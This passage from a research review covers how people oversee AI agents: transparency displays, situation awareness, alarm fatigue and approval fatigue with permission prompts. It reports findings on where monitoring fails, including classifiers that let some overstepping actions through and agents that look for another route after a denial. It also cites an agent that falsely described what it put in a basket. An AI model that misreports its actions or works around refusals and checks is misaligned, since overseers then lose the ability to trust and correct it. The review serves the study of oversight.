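For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary trace, judging four answers with each. Two of the four were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

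The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
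| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The study was small, so the intervals are wide. The result for time is compatible with a large improvement or a slight slowdown, and the rise in misplaced confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

The averages in the paper imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. In a live run, the equivalent would be two fewer false stops and no more bad actions caught. Fewer false stops are useful, but the interface was meant to help people find errors, so the gain is even less encouraging than its size suggests.

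One reason may be that the researchers wrote the requirements and their status by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A list filled in this way repeats the agent's mistakes in a form that is easier to read. Independent checks of each requirement might have produced a different result.

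The format could also be useful while an agent is working, because software can write the requirements before the run and update their status during it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest keeping such an overview on the screen. Assumptions are harder to track, since many arise only when the agent meets an obstacle, and another program would have to detect them. No participants in these studies used either list during a run. Even with the faster interface, they took almost four minutes to catch an error, which is far longer than an overseer usually has before an agent's next action.

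### Results by speed, accuracy and confidence

The table gives the format that did best on each measure, with the setting in which people used it.

| Study and setting | Speed | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues: live task in a simulator | New displays, until late in the scenario | New displays | No measurement reported |
| Sarter and Schroeder: live task in a simulator | No figures in Bragg and colleagues | Either display when right; status display less harmful when wrong | No figures in Bragg and colleagues |
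| Das and colleagues: correcting a halted robot | Not measured | Explanations that gave the cause | Not measured |
| Srivastava and Feigh: approval before an action | No support | Context and explanation about equal | Context and explanation about equal |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three views: review afterwards | Flowchart and citation view about equal | Specification view | Not compared |
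| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study: review afterwards | New interface | Almost no difference | Higher with the new interface, including when wrong |

None of these experiments compared cues with a narrative while a language-model agent was running. The two live tasks involved trained professionals and no language-model agent, and the people who checked a real agent worked at their own pace. A designer who applies any of these results to an overseer with 8 seconds left has to assume either that ordinary users respond to a display as pilots and officers do, or that a format that helps over several minutes also helps over a few seconds.

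In most of these comparisons, the formats differed in content as well as presentation, so one format may have helped people more because it contained a more useful fact. The specification view listed assumptions that the flowchart left out, and the context screens for the Mars landing showed the weather. Pennington and Hastie avoided this problem in their jury experiment by giving everyone the same sentences and varying only the order. Researchers could do the same with a recorded agent run by giving one group the important facts as a list of cues and another group the same facts as a story. Both groups would have until the agent's next action to respond.

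## Situation awareness and agent transparency

An overseer may let a bad action through because they missed the sign of trouble, misread it or misjudged how soon the damage would come. Most experiments on explanation formats count right and wrong decisions, which does not distinguish these failures. Researchers who study pilots and other operators distinguish them using the concept of situation awareness, and some have also used it to decide what an agent's display should contain.

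### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Situation awareness is what a person knows about a changing situation while it unfolds. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, and has three levels:

- *Perception* is noticing the things that matter and what state they are in.
- *Comprehension* is understanding what those things mean together, given one's goals.
- *Projection* is foreseeing what will happen next.

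*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the three levels of situation awareness with a military pilot. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together (perception), infers their aims from their grouping and location (comprehension), and judges how likely they are to attack (projection).

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* names attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. An overseer can attend to only part of a busy screen and has to remember things no longer on it, such as the date they asked for. Awareness also takes time to build, so a person who comes back from another window starts with very little.

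*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that all three levels are harder to reach with open-ended agents. With older systems, projection usually meant predicting a well-specified next step. An agent may revise its plan in the background, with only a subtle change on the screen to show it.

### Freezing the screen to ask questions

The most common objective measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes how researchers pause the task, black out the screen and ask questions at each of the three levels. They can then compare the answers with what was happening in the task.

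Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to buy two refundable train tickets for Friday. Friday's refundable tickets have sold out, so the agent puts two non-refundable Saturday tickets in the basket. A researcher could black out the screen as the agent opens the payment page and ask:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What day are the tickets in the basket for? | Saturday |
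| Comprehension | Do they match the request? | No, the day and the refund terms are both wrong |
| Projection | What happens if you do nothing? | The agent pays, and nobody can get the money back |

The right remedy may depend on the answer. An overseer who says "Saturday" but thinks the tickets match the request has seen the cue without understanding it, and might do better if the display put the requested day beside the chosen one. An overseer who sees the mismatch but expects the agent to ask before paying needs a warning about the agent's next step.

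*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used a short version of the technique. The researchers asked one question per level about each ground vehicle, five times in a trial, for a maximum of 30 points. A similar test for an overseer with two agents would need only six questions at each pause.

Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness. The best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, has ten questions and combines the ratings like this:

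*awareness = understanding − (demands on attention − supply of attention)*

Asking people to rate their own awareness is quicker, but those who have missed something may still give themselves high ratings, just as programmers who missed silent defects were confident in their code.

Freezing the task also has drawbacks. It tests memory, but an overseer at work can look back at the screen. The questions may also teach people what to watch, since someone who has had to name the day on a ticket will probably check the day next time. Some researchers instead send the questions as messages while the task continues, but this gives participants more to do.

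### Out of the loop

People who supervise automation often know less about what is happening than people who do the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, someone typing a date into a booking form has to think about the date, but someone watching an agent fill in the form doesn't, and may be looking at something else.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation kept people partly in the loop, improving their perception but not their comprehension. Similarly, a person overseeing a browsing agent might be able to list every page it visited but not explain why there are Saturday tickets in the basket. Comprehension matters most when something has failed and the person has to work out what to do.

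Wright and colleagues also reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman and others, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer that ignores the person. Three neighbouring levels resemble the three settings in which people oversee agents:

| Level | What the system does | Nearest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval before an action |
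| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Live intervention |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Review afterwards |

As an agent gains autonomy, the person does less and may also understand less by the time they have to step in. Wright and colleagues report mixed results from earlier work with RoboLeader, a simulated agent that manages a team of robots for one person. In one study, participants finished missions sooner with its help but were no better at detecting targets. In another, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve awareness or performance, and performance sometimes got worse at the highest level.

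One way to keep the person informed is to hand some of the work back to them, but this gives up part of the benefit of having an agent. Transparency is meant to keep them informed while the agent still does that work.

### What a transparent display shows

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels into a model of what an agent should show its overseer. The model has three kinds of information, which a browsing agent could show as follows:

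| Kind of information | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and goals | The agent's current state, aims and proposed actions | Buying 2 tickets for Saturday |
| Reasons | Why it chose them, and what constrained it | Friday's refundable tickets were sold out |
| Projections | Likely consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | No refund after payment |

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues say the levels of transparency don't have to build on each other in this way. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. In the example, leaving out the reason cuts the message from 15 words to 9 and the reading time from 3.6 seconds to about 2.2.

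That suggestion is close to what an overseer with a few seconds to act needs, but Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested it. Whether it works would depend on what the person wants. For example, a user who cannot travel on Saturday will stop the purchase whatever the reason for it, but one who would accept Saturday if Friday were impossible needs to know that Friday's tickets have sold out.

The aim of transparency is for people to accept an agent's suggestions when they are right and refuse them when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more, because trust should fall if a display reveals that the agent is unreliable.

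### Reasons and uncertainty in a vehicle control task

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants approved the recommendation or chose the alternative before any action was taken. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight.

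The simplest display gave only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the speed of the vehicles and the area they could cover, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart. The fullest display also stated what the agent was unsure of, for example how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara's review gives the figures behind this table:

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
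|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Given how often the agent was wrong, these rates mean that participants chose correctly in about 68, 80 and 86 percent of missions. Giving reasons helped them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Stating the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good recommendations but helped them reject bad ones, which amounts to stopping more bad actions without adding false stops. The fuller displays did not increase response time or workload.

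Two features of the experiment probably made transparency look more useful than it would be with many of today's agents. First, the information in the agent's reasons was always accurate. The agent went wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which participants could get from messages. Participants had to combine these accurate messages with the agent's reasons, but they never had to check whether the agent had described its own plan correctly. Second, participants had another plan ready whenever they rejected the first. An overseer who stops an agent from buying train tickets may have to find another train, and so could be more reluctant to refuse.

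### A reason that helped and a detail that didn't

Wright and colleagues found that adding information can also undo a benefit. In their first experiment, 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they accepted or refused it. They were again approving actions in advance, although they also had to watch camera views for threats and read a new message about every 30 seconds.

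RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and participants should have refused 6 of them. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago the information had arrived.

| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions refused (of 12) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
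|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

Giving participants a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but the age of the report undid roughly 70 percent of that improvement. The differences in how many good suggestions participants refused could easily be due to chance. Without a reason, participants averaged 14.1 correct choices out of 18, not much better than the 12 they would have made by accepting every suggestion.

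The group that did best also trusted RoboLeader least and found it least usable. Chen and colleagues expected the low trust, since an agent that is wrong a third of the time doesn't deserve much. But a designer who picked a display by asking users which they preferred would have rejected the one that led to the best performance.

Wright and colleagues think showing the age of a report did harm because it created ambiguity. A participant who learns that a fog report is six hours old still doesn't know whether the fog is there. Mercado and colleagues' display, by contrast, showed what was uncertain. That may be why its extra line helped and the report's age didn't, though the two experiments differed in many other ways. A browsing agent that shows "Price checked 6 hours ago" creates the same ambiguity as the fog report, and "Price may have changed, not rechecked" would leave the overseer less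 to work out.

Wright and colleagues describe the wrong acceptances as complacency, but counting them doesn't show why people made them. Decision times across all suggestions averaged about 7.5 to 8 seconds in every group, with no significant differences, so participants who saw the age of the report do not seem to have rushed. Confusion could explain their mistakes as well as complacency could.

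In a second experiment, the map also showed what participants might meet on the suggested route, not just on the original one. The agent's reason now made little difference to how often people wrongly accepted its suggestion. Adding the age of the report again seemed to make performance worse, but people also decided faster this time, which fits the complacency explanation better. Wright and colleagues found that the results depended more on individual differences, too. One interpretation is that a reason helps most when the overseer has no other way to learn the facts in it. For example, a user who can already see "Friday: sold out" on the page would gain little from the agent repeating it.

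### Experiments that measured awareness

These experiments mostly measured decisions, but others measured what people knew. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants watched live as a simulated robot in a squad of soldiers dealt with obstacles. The simulation stopped at an obstacle, and participants answered questions about the robot. They did not have to decide what the robot did.

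Participants had similar scores for perception with all the displays. They scored higher for comprehension and projection when the display added predicted outcomes to the reasons. When it also added uncertainty, these scores no longer differed reliably from those with the simpler displays.

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, worked with professionals. They asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the display of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings, in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Because the navigators interpreted the display and did not intervene, the experiment doesn't belong to any of the three oversight settings.

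More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their mental workload. Heavy traffic generally made awareness worse, but transparency cancelled this effect for comprehension. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution with this design in time-critical work. A ship's officer may have minutes before a collision, but for an overseer with 8 seconds, a display that improves understanding slightly too late is worse than a cruder one.

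### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers agree that some transparency helps, but not on how much. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, cites Wickens and colleagues' review of 15 studies, which found significant support for transparency as a way to reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Bhaskara's earlier review of five studies was more cautious, finding that showing an agent's reasons tended to improve decisions, but that adding predictions and uncertainty did not reliably improve them further.

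In one of those five studies, people planned routes for a simulated team of soldiers. In an experiment that gave the team a robot, participants who saw predictions as well as reasons used more of the robot's fuel than those who saw only reasons. Participants also spent longer at each checkpoint with either of these displays than with the simplest one. Results for trust and usability conflicted across studies.

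The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because an overseer can benefit from a display that gives reasons and then gain nothing from a third or fourth kind of information. The National Academies committee also found that studies differed widely in what they counted as transparency. The fullest display showed uncertainty in one study and the age of a report in another.

Bhaskara's five studies are not very independent either, because Chen, who led the work on the transparency model, co-authored at least four of them. Only one of the five measured situation awareness. Transparency may well improve decisions by improving awareness, as the model assumes, but a study that measures only decisions can't show this.

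Bhaskara listed time pressure among the questions for future research. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that under time pressure an agent can only compress information or omit it. They imagine a computer navigator guiding a human driver to a series of places. When there are a few places to visit, the navigator shows the exact position of each. When too many are added too quickly, it shows only the next one and how densely the others cluster on the map. The driver would need to practise with both kinds of map beforehand.

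A browsing agent could similarly replace a stream of clicks with "Comparing tickets on 3 sites, nothing bought". This summary omits detail an overseer might need to spot a wrong date. Scali and Macredie offer the idea as a hypothesis, without results.

### Transparency now, explanation later

The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which gives a person a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which provides the logic or reasons behind what it did after the fact. Product descriptions often mix the two. Endsley makes a similar distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*. Transparency covers the present and near future and supports situation awareness, while explanations mainly cover the past and help build a mental model, the person's idea of how the system works.

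In the train example, the message "Buying 2 tickets for Saturday, no refund" is transparency. After the run, the agent might explain that it picks the nearest available date when the requested one has sold out. This explanation comes too late to save the money, but next time the user can write "Friday only" or will know to watch the date.

The committee believes that people in fast-moving situations rely mainly on the real-time display, and that explanations help them by improving their understanding for future situations. When people have time to read, both the display and the explanation can affect the decision. A permission prompt that waits for an answer gives people that time, which is why a reason could help the participants in Wright and colleagues' first experiment.

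This distinction is separate from the one between cues and narratives, since a list of cues can be part of a training course and a one-sentence story can appear during a run. Chen and colleagues' model also includes reasons, which Endsley would mostly associate with explanation. It is more useful to ask whether the reader needs the information for this action or for later ones.

Some evidence suggests that people work better with robots after reviewing an earlier trial. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, 66 people worked with robots, reviewed the trial and then did another. Their performance improved significantly, but practice may account for part of the gain because the study compared a first trial with a second.

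Learning of this kind becomes less useful when the system changes. The committee expects people to struggle to keep an accurate mental model of AI that changes over time, and some researchers conclude that people will have to rely more on real-time displays. Others argue that people in demanding situations are too busy to study a display, so they have to gain that understanding from training and briefings before the task or a debriefing after it. The committee left the question open for research.

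### What overseers of language-model agents are aware of

Grunde-McLaughlin et al. and Dissanayake et al. both had people judge finished work, so neither team could pause a live run and ask what a person knew at that moment. Other recent studies suggest where awareness fails.

Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the agent. An agent's messages mostly support the second. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants set up their own agents and tried to work out why the agents behaved as they did. Eleven participants looked at the agent's stated reasoning, and only six went on to examine the inputs to its actions. One participant asked for a large latte, but the agent put a medium one in the basket and wrote that it had added a large. A participant who relied on that message would have known what the agent reported but been wrong about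 which size was in the basket.

Chen and colleagues assume in their model that showing an agent's actions helps people perceive them. But a language-model agent can describe its own actions falsely, and the overseer then lacks even the first level of situation awareness, an accurate perception of what the agent is doing.

People supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs had related trouble. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) lists several reasons why supervision failed. Some people focused on their conversation with the agent instead of the website, some missed details because they saw a reduced view of the page, and some had seen such tricks so often that the tricks seemed normal. The study recorded only two to four instances of each, too few to show how common they are.

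A person who approves an agent's actions still needs situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues point out that answering a permission prompt requires the person to judge the decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. They argue that current interfaces are not designed to support all of this at once. The prompt for the train tickets might show the price and the seller, while the user has to recall which day they requested in a message 20 minutes earlier.

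Showing one step at a time may reduce that burden. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an interface that shows what a spreadsheet agent did at each step and why. Users can question the reasoning, correct the step or try another approach before the next step starts. The paper argues that a mistake that is easy to see in the step where it happens can be invisible in the final total.

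Users of the interface found the results easier to understand and recognised their own reasoning in the agent's steps, but people can find a result understandable and still miss its errors. The interface also depends on the agent waiting, so we can learn little from it about runs that continue while the person reads.

### From awareness to intervention

Better awareness ought to produce better interventions, and sometimes does. But Wright and colleagues' first experiment measured both, and they did not rise together. Participants answered 18 questions at each level of awareness over the three missions, and their scores could fall below zero:

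| Display | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 1.4 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 3.25 |
| With reason | 0.1 | 13.2 | 3.9 | 1.14 |
| With reason and age of report | 3.9 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 2.65 |

Participants who saw the age of the report scored highest on perception and projection, but accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. This is partly because the perception questions were about people and objects around the convoy. Knowing about these would help someone spot a threat but not judge a change of route. Comprehension scores matched the decisions more closely, and were highest in the group that made the fewest mistakes. However, scores varied so much between participants that the group differences in comprehension and projection could be due to chance.

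An overseer can score well on a test of situation awareness and still miss the facts needed to decide whether to intervene. People watching an agent buy tickets, for example, may all know which website it is on without having noticed the date on the tickets. For the score to be informative about interventions, the test questions have to cover the facts that separate a good action from a bad one.

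A person who has the right information may still fail to intervene. Many of the crews who continued with a bad landing plan had seen the signs that conditions were changing. In some agent products, even an alert user has no working stop button. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them. Preventing bad actions and helping people deal with them may need different designs.

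Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that giving people more information will be enough in the long run. They want systems that respond to the person, for instance by noticing that someone has missed a relevant signal and either telling them or acting on it. If a user looked away while the date changed from Friday to Saturday, such an agent would pause before paying. Chiou and Lee are still developing criteria for this responsiveness and have not yet tested them with users.

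People can also intervene well with very little awareness. The fire captain who ordered a crew out of a burning house didn't know what was wrong, but leaving was still right because it risked little compared with staying. How much awareness an overseer needs likewise depends on the intervention. Seeing "Saturday" and feeling that something is wrong may be enough to pause an agent. To correct it, the overseer has to understand that it has changed the day and the refund terms. To take over the booking, they also need to know what the agent has already reserved and how long the website will hold it.

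## Overload, alarms and repeated approval requests

A person supervising coding agents may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often while doing other work, so how well an explanation works depends partly on how busy the reader is.

### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available, so the same prompt adds more of it on a busy day. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six scales from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight:

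*workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15*

Someone who has just supervised an agent for an hour might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

The weighted score is 66. Many researchers use an unweighted average instead, which here is about 51, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

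A low workload score may mean that the display made the job easier, or that the overseer stopped reading and approved everything. Researchers can learn little from the score unless they also count how many bad actions people caught. In the transparency experiment with unmanned vehicles, which measured both, fuller displays improved decisions without raising workload.

### Attention over a long watch

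People miss more rare events after they have been watching for a while. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to report each jump. Participants missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

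Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that sustained watching tires people because it takes effort, citing high workload ratings on the NASA-TLX for such tasks. Their argument contradicts the common assumption that an overseer with nothing to do is resting.

An agent's trace is more varied than a blank dial, and an overseer can scroll back, so Mackworth's figures may not apply to overseeing agents. But his signals were about as rare (12 in 1,800 movements) as bad actions might be in a live agent run, and nothing prompted the participants to look. Two obvious ways to spare people a long watch are to have software raise an alarm when something seems wrong, or to have it stop the agent and ask for approval.

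### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have relied on alarms for decades, and many now regard them as a hazard. Alarm fatigue occurs when staff hear so many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, that they respond slowly or not at all. In 2010 a patient died at a US medical centre after a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

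*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) retells that case and reports on a month of recording every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

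Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the patients' other readings and judged 88.8 percent of them false. An alarm was false if, for example, the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but arterial blood pressure hadn't fallen. Movement as harmless as brushing one's teeth could set off a false alarm. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat.

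Alarm overload is also common outside San Francisco. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85 to 99 percent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that intensive care nurses spend 35 percent of their working hours reacting to alarms.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how often staff ignored them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that people generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but that evidence on the strength of the link is lacking and researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue. The hospital data clearly show that most alarms are false, but they are less clear on how much harm the false alarms do.

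Two of the proposed remedies would suit agents. The monitors could use all the heart signals they already collect, since a signal that looks absent on one lead is often visible on another. They could also sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, only when it starts and when it ends. Similarly, a coding agent that has to work outside its project folder could trigger one alert when it leaves the folder and another when it returns, instead of one per command.

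### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The same arithmetic that makes a single sign weak evidence of a bad action partly explains the nurses' experience. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous, and a detector catches 89 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It will flag about 4.5 dangerous actions and about 50 safe ones, so only about 8 percent of its roughly 54 alarms will be real.

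Making the detector more sensitive barely changes this, but making it less jumpy changes it a great deal:

| Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Alarms per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 5% | 54 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 55 | 9% |
| 89% | 0.4% | 8 | 53% |

The 0.4 percent is realistic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as Anthropic's figure for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on real traffic. The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage flags 8.5 percent of safe actions, and a slower second stage reasons about each flagged action and clears most of them. If a person had to do the second stage's work, they would get about 85 false alarms in every 1,000 safe actions. The drawback of the second stage is that 17 percent of the actions in which the agent overstepped get through.

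### How unreliable an alert can be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies of people working with fallible warning and diagnosis systems. They estimated that when a system was right less than about 70 percent of the time, people did worse with it than with no help. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, probably because busy people rely on the system to free attention for their other tasks.

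Pilots flying into ice did badly with a display that was right exactly 70 percent of the time, so the threshold depends on the task. A detector can also exceed the threshold and still give mostly false alarms, which is the problem that overseers of agents have. The first detector in the table is right about 95 percent of all actions, but 92 percent of its alarms are false. When bad actions are rare, a designer needs to know what share of alarms are real, because that is what an overseer experiences.

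People notice what share of alarms are real and adjust how often they respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied this share in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, and most participants responded to roughly that proportion of alarms. An overseer who did this with the first detector would respond to 8 percent of its alarms. If they chose them at random, they would stop about 7 percent of the dangerous actions, although the detector had flagged 89 percent.

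An explanation helps here because the overseer no longer has to choose among the alarms at random. A cue such as "Deletes 2,310 files, expected 40" takes about 2 seconds to read, so reading one for each of the 54 alarms would take less than two minutes. Reading a five-part briefing for each alarm, like those fire crews use, would take about ten minutes, most of it spent on actions that were fine.

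### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

A distracted person can miss an alarm, and although they can't miss a permission prompt, they can approve it without reading it. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how often this happens. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

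Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
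| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed were harder for anyone to recognise.

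The 0.6 points don't measure how much a person adds behind a classifier, because every tester also had to answer all the ordinary prompts. Nobody in the study saw only the few actions that a classifier was unsure about. Someone who did would have far more attention for each, but might also become careless, knowing that software had already checked the rest.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the permission-prompt equivalent of alarm fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

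Even when testers were fresh, they approved the command 83 percent of the time, so breaks and shorter sessions could prevent only a small share of these mistakes. Most must have other causes, such as low stakes, a habit from earlier work, or a prompt that didn't make the danger clear.

The study can't distinguish these because Anthropic tested only one prompt format. A prompt that gave the number of files without a saved copy might have done much better. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused. The company was testing its own product shortly before changing the default. These limitations make the exact size of the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent uncertain, but the gap is too large for them to explain it entirely.

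Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model did the grading, and only flagged sessions were included.

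In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue makes constant prompting unsafe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11 percent of the commands. His solution is to run agents where they can't reach anything they could damage.

### Plans get more scrutiny than permissions

Users who approve nearly every command are much more critical of plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

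Attention does not explain all of the difference. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the task done another way, and most single commands are harmless. But plans are also easier to review. The user sees a plan once, before the work starts, in language close to their own request, whereas commands appear mid-task in a notation that many people read slowly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found evidence of the second problem in 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, which the paper attributes to prompts that were too frequent and too uninformative.

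By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. This matters if software treats those approvals as a reason to ask less often. The paper also notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request, so a person who correctly refuses one command may have to recognise the same action again in a different form.

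It suggests that the prompt show whether the user could undo the action, so that a busy person could skim requests for reversible actions and focus on the rest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) goes further and recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some outright. It also recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, which is consistent with the greater scrutiny that plans receive.

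The same study found that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely if they watch its output and interrupt when necessary. They may reasonably expect to catch a problem as it happens. But a command that deletes files can finish before anyone presses Escape, so watching the output is a poor substitute for reading the request to run that command.

### Where the classifier does badly

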